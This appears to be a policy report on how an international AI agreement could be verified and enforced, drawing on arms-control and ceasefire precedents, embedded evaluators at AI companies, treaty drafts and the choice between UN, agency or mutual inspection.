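| A secure processor beside each existing chip | Design, testing and installation | Under two years for one version's design and testing, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| New security features inside AI chips | Redesigned chips and the help of chip makers | Several years, according to Harack and colleagues |
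| Full verification of rules on data-centre computing | Several of the above, plus a facility that both sides trust | Within a few years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months looks optimistic. That may be enough time to make and fit a simple device, but the next task is to prove from the recorded data that the chips ran only the declared job, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They expect governments to be able to get around both the chip-based methods and the external devices until research has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart also write that most of the methods they studied need years of research first.

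The number of devices is also a problem. Precise accounting might require one for every chip, and by one estimate Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024 alone. One device for each rack of servers would be much cheaper but less precise.

Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without either seeing the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device in 2020, and a government could put far more effort into an attack. Intel also counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related security technologies in 2024.

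These timetables count from the start of a serious effort, not from the reports' publication, and early funding was small. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices, with $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for similar hardware. Even at the top of that range, the total is less than a sixth of what the United States spent on its sensor mission in the Sinai, without adjusting for inflation.

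People are the most readily available source of evidence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. To hide a comparable project, a government would have to keep many such people quiet. Inspectors could interview them separately and compare their answers. They could also let employees see part of their employer's declaration in confidence and report anything false in it. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

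Scher and Thiergart argue that wider access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors without reliable devices could still learn a lot if they were allowed to read the code and talk to the engineers. But companies and governments will be most reluctant to give this kind of access.

### What the hosts would be risking

The most valuable thing in a data centre is the file that holds a model's weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive that a visitor could carry in a pocket. Anyone who copied the file could run the model without paying to train it. Training methods may be even harder to protect, because an engineer can remember them.

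Governments also have reason to worry that a rival could build a network tap that spies on the data centre or sabotages it. Inspection has served as cover for other purposes before, as with UNSCOM's listening equipment in Iraq. Military and intelligence agencies may also use the same buildings for secret work. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that they have less to fear from inspections.

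Some of these risks are manageable. Baker and colleagues suggest that every party use the same simple device, with a published design, and that the host take apart a random sample to check for hidden parts. The host could also limit how much data leaves the trusted facility. If inspectors receive only a thousand yes-or-no answers a day, they take away at most 125 bytes daily, and copying the two-terabyte model would take more than 40 million years. But a short description of a training trick could fit into a few days' answers, so the host would also need to approve the questions or the program that asks them.

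### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, deals with the same conflict between inspection and secrecy. A member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory. The host may not refuse, but it can negotiate how much the inspectors see in order to protect its secrets. Under this procedure, called managed access, the host must still demonstrate compliance.

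Under the convention's rules, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has concealed has nothing to do with a violation.

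The 1995 United Nations study held that secrets can be protected during verification. The government experts who approved it included a Chinese and a Russian official but no American, and their approval was unanimous. But they finished their work before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The United States also weakened the rules for itself. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and it forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The American government might object at least as strongly to sending an AI model to a neutral data centre.

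Several of the convention's techniques would carry over to AI, although this is an inference. Inspectors could use a program that reports only whether a training run exceeded the limit, much as chemical inspectors use a test that reports only whether a listed chemical is present. They could also choose halls at random, as chemical inspectors do with buildings.

Covering equipment would work less well in a data centre than in a chemical inspection. A chemist can test for a nerve agent without learning a company's recipe for a pesticide. In a data centre, the code, training data and weights are both the company's secrets and the inspectors' evidence, so if the host hides them, there is little left to check. The reports on AI verification therefore rely heavily on a facility where a computer can examine material that inspectors are not allowed to see.

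The convention also lets a host keep inspectors outside a challenged site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. That delay would be too long for an AI agreement unless devices in the data centre had already recorded what the chips were doing.

### The outside assessors of 2026

In late 2026 two American companies began letting outsiders in voluntarily. Dario Amodei pledged in September that Anthropic would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

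Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

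A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the organisations published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor and company | What it may see | What it may publish |
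|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with access similar to an employee's | Its risk assessments, with redactions where Anthropic requires them |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for a team of six over four months | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
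| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with their raw reasoning and selected safety tests, for six weeks | A report on released models only, with redactions of non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it and also approves the people Transluce sends. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it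 independently.

Both organisations secured the right to explain how these limits affected their work. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what the assessors could not examine. The OSCE similarly reported the roadblocks its patrols met in Ukraine.

METR's first report under its arrangement with Anthropic shows how redactions can make an inspector's findings harder for outsiders to check. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data, including figures on training compute. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's statement that Anthropic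 had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement, which a rival government would find much harder to accept than METR's usual readers do.

### Permission and obligation

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account because it has too few people, its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has acknowledged such ties, though its openness about the redactions suggests that it is not simply protecting its host. The point about withdrawal is stronger, because an AI company that has only volunteered access can end it or decline to renew it after a critical report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

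An agreement between states would require governments and, through their laws, companies to give inspectors access. A government could still obstruct inspectors or withdraw its consent, as Eritrea did with the UN, but the other parties would know what it had promised and could treat a refusal as a violation. By contrast, OpenAI breaks no rule if it declines a request from Transluce. Transluce can complain to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms Transluce has published don't provide for an appeal to an outside body.

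The assessors' task also differs from a treaty inspector's. They study how selected models behave and how well the company's safeguards work. They are not asked to count all the company's chips or rule out an undeclared training run. The United States learns nothing about data centres in China from their presence in San Francisco, and their presence gives China no reason to trust a report by an American organisation.

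Voluntary access can still be useful alongside a duty to grant access. Krawec says states may report extra trade data to the IAEA, or report more often than their agreements require. The agency can compare these reports with compulsory declarations and its own inspections. The AI assessors have no international declarations or inspections against which to check what a company chooses to show them. The White House accord comes closer to an obligation, because the companies that signed it pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But they made that pledge to the American government, and it gives no other country the right to send an inspector.

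## Who decides that an agreement has been broken, and what follows?

Suppose inspectors visit a data centre, find 5,000 undeclared chips and report them. Somebody then has to decide whether the government hid the chips, the company hid them from the government, or a clerk left a page out of the declaration. Somebody also has to decide how to respond. Reporting, attribution and response are separate jobs, and ceasefires have often failed because nobody had the authority to do one of them.

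### Minsk: thousands of reports and no culprit

Charap and colleagues argue that a robust ceasefire needs ways to observe violations, attribute them and make them costly. The Minsk agreements in Ukraine provided only a way to observe them. By March 2022 the OSCE mission had published at least 2,887 reports. Its monitors could count the shells that landed in a village, but they had no authority to declare who was responsible. They were unlikely to get that authority because any change to the mandate needed Russia's agreement.

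The reports went to the Trilateral Contact Group, where Ukraine, Russia and the OSCE discussed how to carry out the agreements. The group had no procedure for acting on the reports. An official involved in the talks told RAND that meetings lacked clear agendas and minutes, and often turned into petty quarrels, for instance about what had happened at the previous meeting. Russian and Ukrainian officers also ran a joint centre to support the ceasefire, until the Russians left in December 2017. The agreements did not name Russia as a party to the conflict, so a finding against the separatists would have placed no formal responsibility on Russia.

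The Minsk agreements also set no penalty for a violation. The European Union tied the lifting of its economic sanctions on Russia to full implementation of the agreements, but it renewed the sanctions as a package every six months and did not adjust them after a night of heavy shelling or a quiet month.

The OSCE mission avoided assigning blame partly because Russia had the power to close it. The OSCE was also helping to mediate, and PILPG warns that a monitor who mediates has a conflict of interest when reporting violations. Not assigning blame may have helped the monitors stay in the country for almost eight years, but guards still kept them out of many of the places that mattered most.

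The OSCE mission did not say who had broken the rules, but its reports often gave the direction a shell had come from, or the side of the line on which monitors had found a weapon, so a careful reader could sometimes work it out. However, a government that did not want to act could always point out that the OSCE had blamed nobody.

### Iraq: "consider" or "decide"?

Unlike the OSCE mission, the UN Security Council had the authority to declare Iraq in breach of the 1991 ceasefire and authorise war. But any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution.

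The most serious dispute was over the term "material breach", a violation grave enough to release the other side from its obligations. The Council had authorised force against Iraq in 1990, and the ceasefire had suspended that authority. The American and British governments argued that a material breach would revive it, so declaring one could start a war.

On 8 November 2002 the Council adopted resolution 1441, which found Iraq already in material breach and gave it a final opportunity to comply. False statements in a new declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach, which the Council would meet to "consider". China, France and Russia said in a joint statement that the resolution gave no automatic permission to use force. The American ambassador agreed that the text had no "hidden triggers", but said it did not stop any country from acting if the Council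 failed to. The vote was unanimous partly because each government could read the resolution in its own way.

Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages a month later. Blix told the Council that it left many old questions unanswered, but he did not rule on whether this was a breach. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, called it one on 19 December. France, Russia and Germany, which then had a temporary seat, wanted inspections to continue. In February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution stating that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. France said it would vote against the resolution, and on 17 March the sponsors abandoned it without a vote. Britain's attorney general advised that a vote was unnecessary, because resolution 1441 required the Council only to consider a breach, not to decide what to do about it. The invasion began on 20 March.

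Hardly anyone on the Council thought the declaration was complete. Council members disagreed about how serious the gaps were and, above all, about who was entitled to judge. More evidence about the declaration could not have settled the second question. The parties to an AI agreement would face the same dispute if they promised to "consider" violations without saying who makes the finding, by what vote, and what the finding permits.

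### Should the findings be public?

A confidential report lets a government correct a violation without humiliation, and protects company secrets and informants. It also lets the governments that receive it do nothing without anyone noticing. When Verjee was advising the mediators in South Sudan, they argued over whether to publicise the monitors' findings.

His later research suggests that a public report can influence a party even if it carries no penalty. When monitors report that a commander must move his guns by Friday, they make a vague promise specific and more or less commit themselves to reporting on Saturday whether he did. The commander can then either comply or defy them in public.

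Publication has other drawbacks. The parties can ignore a report, distort it or use it to attack each other, and they can exploit its omissions to justify their own conduct. Verjee also finds that monitors may change how they report after a party criticises them or restricts their access. Pressure from the parties therefore partly shapes the public record, and a softer report does not always mean that a party has behaved better.

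A sensible compromise for AI would be to keep the technical evidence confidential but publish the history of the case. Inspectors could send the evidence only to the parties, and make public when they raised a concern, when they gained access and whether the matter is closed. Publishing those facts would make it much harder for a government to suppress a complaint, and would reveal nothing about how to build a model.

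### Findings and force in a draft AI treaty

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website has a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is unusually specific about violations. The treaty would create an agency with a 15-member executive council. The five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states would sit on it, and none would have a veto.

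| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a concern | Any party | The accused must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within 5 days |
| Challenge inspection of a suspected site | A majority of the council | The host must give access within 24 hours |
| Finding of a violation | A majority of the council | None |
| Penalty | The council, which may demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions | None |
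| "Protective Action", up to a military strike | Any party with credible evidence | The council reviews it afterwards |

Two rules in the draft make attribution easier. Each government must prevent everyone in its jurisdiction from exceeding the limits on training, so it cannot escape responsibility by blaming a company. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development over the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would have to show how large a training run was and where it happened, but not what its developers intended. But a company that went slightly over a limit by mistake would be in the same legal category as a secret weapons programme.

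The timetable is fast by diplomatic standards but slow for AI. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By the earlier arithmetic, ten thousand chips of the 2023 generation could pass that limit in about 28 hours, before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint. The draft would put any group of more than 16 such chips under continuous monitoring, so the delay would matter mainly for hidden chips, which are the ones challenge inspections are meant to find.

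Information about declared training runs would normally stay confidential. But if the agency found a violation, it would have to give every party enough information to judge for itself. This would help prevent a repeat of the dispute over American intelligence on Iraq, in which other governments could not check much of the evidence.

The provision for Protective Actions is more troubling. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A government should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first, but it may act immediately in an emergency. The council does not have to find a violation beforehand, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. In effect, the draft lets each government decide for itself whether there has been a breach, the issue that divided the Security Council in 2003.

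*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version with the same provision. The paper argues that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, so it is better to spell out when force is acceptable and when it must end. Its precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, and a promise not to retaliate would offer little assurance.

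*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that, once leaders understood this, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce an agreement. That could be true of leaders who see the danger this way. But a government might believe that it alone could control such a system, or that its rival was already cheating. It would then need a trustworthy finding about what its rival was doing, even if nobody ever imposed a penalty.

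### Inspections that nobody has to request

Somebody has to request an inspection before there can be a finding of a violation. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose removing that step. A global network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that operators share voluntarily. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. They want the trigger to be automatic because, they say, states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron.

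The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports half of this argument. The convention makes challenge inspections very easy to start. A member's request goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. Yet no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, even against suspects without patrons, so the record cannot show that patronage was the reason. States may also have held back because an accuser might have to reveal intelligence, face a demand for an inspection in return, and hand its rival a public victory if the inspectors found nothing.

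States have preferred milder methods than challenge inspections. In 2021, 45 of them sent Russia formal questions under the Chemical Weapons Convention about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied with questions of its own, and no state requested an inspection.

Patronage clearly did matter in Syria, but at the attribution stage. A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the convention, had blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a Security Council renewal of the team's mandate. The organisation's members, who have no vetoes, voted the following June to let its own staff identify those responsible. An AI agency could likewise protect its power to assign blame by keeping it outside the Security Council from the start.

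Both versions of the AI treaty model their challenge inspections on the convention's, but they would require a vote to approve an inspection, whereas the convention requires a vote to stop one.

| Arrangement | When an inspection goes ahead | What a suspected great power would need to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Unless 31 of 41 council members vote against it | 31 votes from other states |
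| Draft treaty accompanying the book | If 8 of 15 council members vote for it | Seven other members who will not vote for it |
| The version by Scher and colleagues | If the council agrees by consensus; at first it consists of the United States and China | Its own vote, if it is on the council |
| Automatic trigger | If a measurement crosses an agreed level | No votes, but it could still refuse entry |

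The voting rule in the proposal by Scher and colleagues seems to let the United States and China each block an inspection on its own territory. The proposal would partly compensate for this by having both countries run their own verification and receive all of the agency's data unfiltered. The veto would be a realistic concession to the countries whose participation matters most, but challenge inspections would then mainly constrain other countries.

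North Korea provides the closest precedent for an automatic trigger, though the comparison is an inference. In 1992 IAEA laboratories found that North Korean samples did not match the amount of plutonium the country had declared. US satellite images added to the suspicion, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites. Because the request began with the agency's own measurements, no rival state had to make the first accusation. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council called on it to let the inspectors in but imposed no sanctions, and the agency still could not inspect the sites without North Korea's cooperation.

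### How many false alarms?

The Uppsala proposal does not specify how sensitive the triggers should be. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and the published figures for the Sinai sensors are not enough to calculate one.

Suppose a country has 100 monitored data centres and software checks each one daily for signs of prohibited training. If the software wrongly raises the alarm once in every thousand checks, it will produce about 37 false alarms a year. Both draft treaties allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If there is one genuine violation that year and the software catches it, fewer than 3 per cent of the alarms will be real, and inspectors would soon stop expecting to find anything.

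The parties could make the trigger less sensitive. Suppose this cuts false alarms to about four a year, but leaves only a 5 per cent chance of detecting a prohibited run on any given day. The chance of having caught the run would be 79 per cent after 30 days and 95 per cent after 60. A less sensitive trigger could therefore work well against a training run that lasts for months, but it would be almost useless against one that passed a low limit in 28 hours. The calculation also assumes that each day's chance of detection is independent, but an operator that can disguise its power use one day could probably do so the next.

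If every alarm led to a formal accusation, a few false alarms could wreck the agreement. An alarm could instead lead first to a request for that day's computing records, and then to a visit only if the records did not explain the reading. If inspectors also made random visits, they could arrive without outsiders knowing whether an alarm had prompted the visit.

Operators might try to exploit the system too. If automatic inspections counted towards the annual limit of 20, a government could set off harmless alarms in January and face no more inspections until the following year. Automatic inspections would need a separate allowance. The parties would also have to stop a suspected violator from changing the trigger. Under the rules proposed by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including those about how sensitive the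 trigger should be.

### When the suspect has a veto

Suppose the alarm goes off at a large data centre in China or the United States, and the government refuses to let anyone in. The trigger would still have been useful, because every party would have the same data and know that access was refused. But an appeal to the Security Council would fail, because the suspected country could veto any resolution against it. The other parties would need a response that does not depend on that country's vote.

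Charap and colleagues point to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them suspended, so Iran's supporters on the Council could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

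An AI agreement could apply the same idea to trade. If the United States had relaxed its chip export controls as part of the deal, the controls could return automatically when China refused an inspection. China could restore limits on exports of the metals that chip makers need if the United States refused one. Neither penalty would stop a training run already under way, but both would make a long refusal expensive.

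Scher and colleagues mention a much faster response, though they leave it out of their treaty text. American and Chinese officials could agree to install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Either country could use its switch without waiting for a vote, and doing so would directly stop the violation. But a false alarm could destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment, and the switches would be an obvious target for hackers. A switch that paused the chips for a few days while inspectors travelled to the site would be much easier to accept.

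RAND's other suggestion for Ukraine is to let the complying side do something the agreement would otherwise forbid. That side needs nobody's permission, and two armies can match each other gun for gun without making the original violation much worse. The AI equivalent would let the complying country start a large training run, which might produce a second dangerous model. A safer version would let it close one of its data centres to inspectors for each one the violator had closed. That would put pressure on a government that wanted to keep watching its rival, but very little on one that no longer cared what its rival was doing.

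## Should the UN, a new agency or the rival states themselves run the checks?

Somebody would have to hire the AI inspectors, decide where to send them and receive their reports. The UN could do this, the parties could create a new agency by treaty, or each rival government could send its own people into the other's data centres. These options could also be combined, as the UN and the United States did when they divided the monitoring in the Sinai.

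### Who would employ the inspectors?

A UN inspectorate would get its mandate from the Security Council or the General Assembly. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, and the UN can act quickly when the Council's permanent members agree. In 1991, the first inspectors reached Iraq about six weeks after the Council passed its April resolution. But any permanent member can veto a mandate in the Council, and the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, cannot make a country admit inspectors.

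A treaty agency gets its powers from the states that join it. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The IAEA belongs to the UN system, but its own board oversees its routine inspections, so a veto in the Security Council cannot stop them. An agency can also train specialists and keep them between crises.

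A new agency takes a long time to set up. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and needed 65 ratifications to take effect. It had 32 by July 1995, according to that year's United Nations expert study, and came into force only in 1997. An AI treaty could take effect sooner if only the few states with most of the world's AI chips had to ratify it.

Under mutual inspection, rivals check each other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still legally made a missile that looked much like a banned one, so the Americans used X-ray equipment at the gate to tell the two apart.

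| | UN inspectorate | Treaty agency | Mutual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives it authority | Security Council or General Assembly | The states that join | The two rivals |
| Time from agreement to first inspections | About six weeks in Iraq, after a military defeat | More than four years for chemical weapons | Under seven months for the 1987 missile treaty |
| Who receives the findings | The body that gave the mandate, which may publish them | All members, at least in summary | The two rivals, unless they choose to share |
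| How a great power could end it | Veto a renewal, or refuse entry | Leave, or stop paying | Leave |

These times exclude the years of negotiation before each treaty, and the Iraqi case is a poor guide to how fast the UN could start work in a country that could refuse inspections.

### What 33 arms control treaties chose

The best numbers on this choice come from an Uppsala University analysis of 99 compliance mechanisms (provisions for checking that states keep their promises) in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues produced it at a two-day research event in April 2026.

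In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases and used inspectors from an institution, new or existing, in 4.9 per cent. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the difference partly by the difficulty of coordinating many mutual inspections. If 20 countries all inspected one another, there would be 380 pairs of inspector and host, compared with two for two countries. They add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs a new agency modelled on the OPCW, which has experience of working with private industry, and they oppose giving the job to the IAEA.

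The data support this conclusion only modestly. Fewer than half of the multilateral mechanisms used an institution, so states have often managed without one. Under the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, for example, many states inspected each other, and NATO staff helped the alliance's members coordinate their inspections. Coordination would also be easier for AI than for most global treaties as long as only a few countries have very large data centres.

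The numbers are also small. Counts inferred from the published percentages suggest that 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms used an institution, compared with 18 of 38 multilateral ones, so multilateral treaties used institutions about ten times as often. If researchers had classified one more bilateral mechanism as institutional, the ratio would fall to about seven, and one fewer would raise it to about 14. The 99 cases are also far from independent, because several mechanisms can come from the same treaty and many of the bilateral treaties are between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. The data can support the claim that two superpowers usually preferred to inspect each other, but not a precise estimate of how much more often other states use an institution. They also don't show whether the arrangements governments chose worked.

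The analysis covers arms control but not ceasefires, which follow a different pattern. The disputes between Egypt and Israel, and later Ethiopia and Eritrea, were bilateral, yet both pairs relied heavily on outsiders. A likely reason for the difference is that the superpowers had their own satellites and no stronger state to act as referee. The United States and China are in the same position today, so arms control is probably a better guide than ceasefires to who should run the checks.

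Some multilateral treaties already protect national technical means, such as spy satellites. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe forbids both interference and concealment, and the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which has not come into force, also forbids interference. Negotiators of a multilateral AI treaty therefore have wording to copy. Andersson Sundén and colleagues go too far when they infer that a multilateral AI treaty with such protection would be novel. They base this on the Uppsala dataset, in which all ten clauses forbidding interference and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties.

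Wan, Tefera and colleagues, another group at the same event, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces, but it expired in February 2026 without a successor. The parties to an AI agreement would be reviving a practice that states have largely given up, whichever model they chose.

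### How well equipped is the UN?

The 1995 expert study is the fullest statement of the UN's own view of its role. It recommended that the UN help other verification bodies learn from each other, provide common services such as databases and training, and carry out some checks itself. It called the UN "uniquely qualified" to act as a neutral third party, but only where all the parties accept it. It said that a regional organisation, a group of countries or a single country could also fill that role.

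Its practical proposals were modest: a small centre that would analyse satellite and aerial images and charge other organisations for its services, and a training programme for inspectors. The experts thought a UN satellite network would require major investment. They also praised a group of seismologists that had begun working in 1976 on ways to detect nuclear tests, long before governments started to negotiate the test ban treaty. Much of the technical work was already done when those negotiations began. Researchers could start similar work on verifying AI agreements now, before governments decide who will employ the inspectors.

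Sixteen years later the UN still lacked much of the equipment it needed. Dorn (2011), in *Keeping watch*, wrote that the UN had more experience of monitoring peace agreements than any other organisation but relied mainly on primitive or obsolete methods. Only the mission in Lebanon had ground surveillance radar, and only the one in Cyprus had remote-controlled cameras at hotspots. The UN owned about 400 night-vision devices of an old type, had no thermal imagers in its stores and had never deployed its own drones. It used satellite images to make maps, but not to guide operations as they happened.

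The UN had some successes. Infrared cameras on helicopters in East Timor and the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo helped save lives, and the UN could set up excellent communications in remote places quickly. It also had a good vehicle-tracking system, but used it only for its own vehicles.

The UN began flying its own surveillance drones in the Congo in December 2013. In 2021 the Security Council recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeeping, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). But the Secretary-General still made closing the technology gap a priority in his July 2026 review of peace operations. An informal group of experts from the Council's members met for the first time on 18 November to discuss technology, peace and security.

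The UN's slowness in learning to use new equipment matters more for AI than its old equipment shortages, because radars and night-vision devices would be of little use in a data centre. In 2011 the UN had no procedures for using any type of radar, its draft equipment guidelines were at least ten years out of date, and it had adopted its first policy on monitoring technology only in 2010. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An AI inspectorate that took ten years to update its guidelines could not keep up. A new agency would not automatically be faster, but its founders could let a technical board revise the rules without amending the treaty.

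### Money and salaries

The UN's finances are a more immediate problem. In October 2025 it announced that it would send home about a quarter of its peacekeepers, some 13,000 to 14,000 soldiers and police, because it lacked money. Member states owed a record $1.57 billion to its regular budget at the end of that year. In January 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned them of "imminent financial collapse". The General Assembly had approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, but this did not guarantee that members would pay their share.

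Staff would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put annual pay at $80,000 to $130,000 for IAEA and OPCW inspectors and $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI. A hundred inspectors would cost about $8 million to $13 million a year at current inspectors' pay and $50 million to $300 million at the engineers' pay.

But an inspector who counts chips or checks seals does not need to know how to train a leading model. If 20 of the 100 were senior engineers paid $1 million each and the other 80 earned $105,000, salaries would come to about $28 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the UN's regular budget. Governments that wanted an agreement could easily afford these salaries, though equipment would add to the cost, perhaps a great deal if every chip needed a monitoring device.

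Pay rules could be harder to change. The UN ties its professional salaries to those of the US federal civil service, and paying an engineer several times as much as a senior UN official would cause resentment. A new agency could set its own pay scale. It might also borrow engineers from companies for a year or two, though they would then be inspecting former and perhaps future employers. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes it to lose expertise.

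A separate agency would depend on a few large contributors, as the UN does. The United States and China are due to pay about 22 and 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget. If an AI agency used the same scale, the two countries with most of the data centres it had to inspect would supply more than two-fifths of its money. Either could slow inspections by paying late. The members could reduce this risk by requiring several years' contributions in advance and holding them in reserve. With mutual inspection, each country pays for its own inspectors, and a country that wants to know what its rival is doing has good reason to fund them.

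### What governments said in 2026

The UN has two new bodies that deal with AI, but neither inspects anything. According to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026), an independent scientific panel of 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss policy. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres says the dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence. He told the Security Council on 24 November that he also wanted common methods to verify risks and credible, independent oversight.

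The United States opposes international oversight of AI. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that it was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The next day France chaired a Security Council meeting on the risks of the most advanced AI models. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*).

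CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces this American position to the AI plan of July 2025, in which the administration complained of burdensome regulation and growing Chinese influence in international bodies. The administration would rather set standards by getting other countries to use American technology. It does not oppose verification itself, though. In 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

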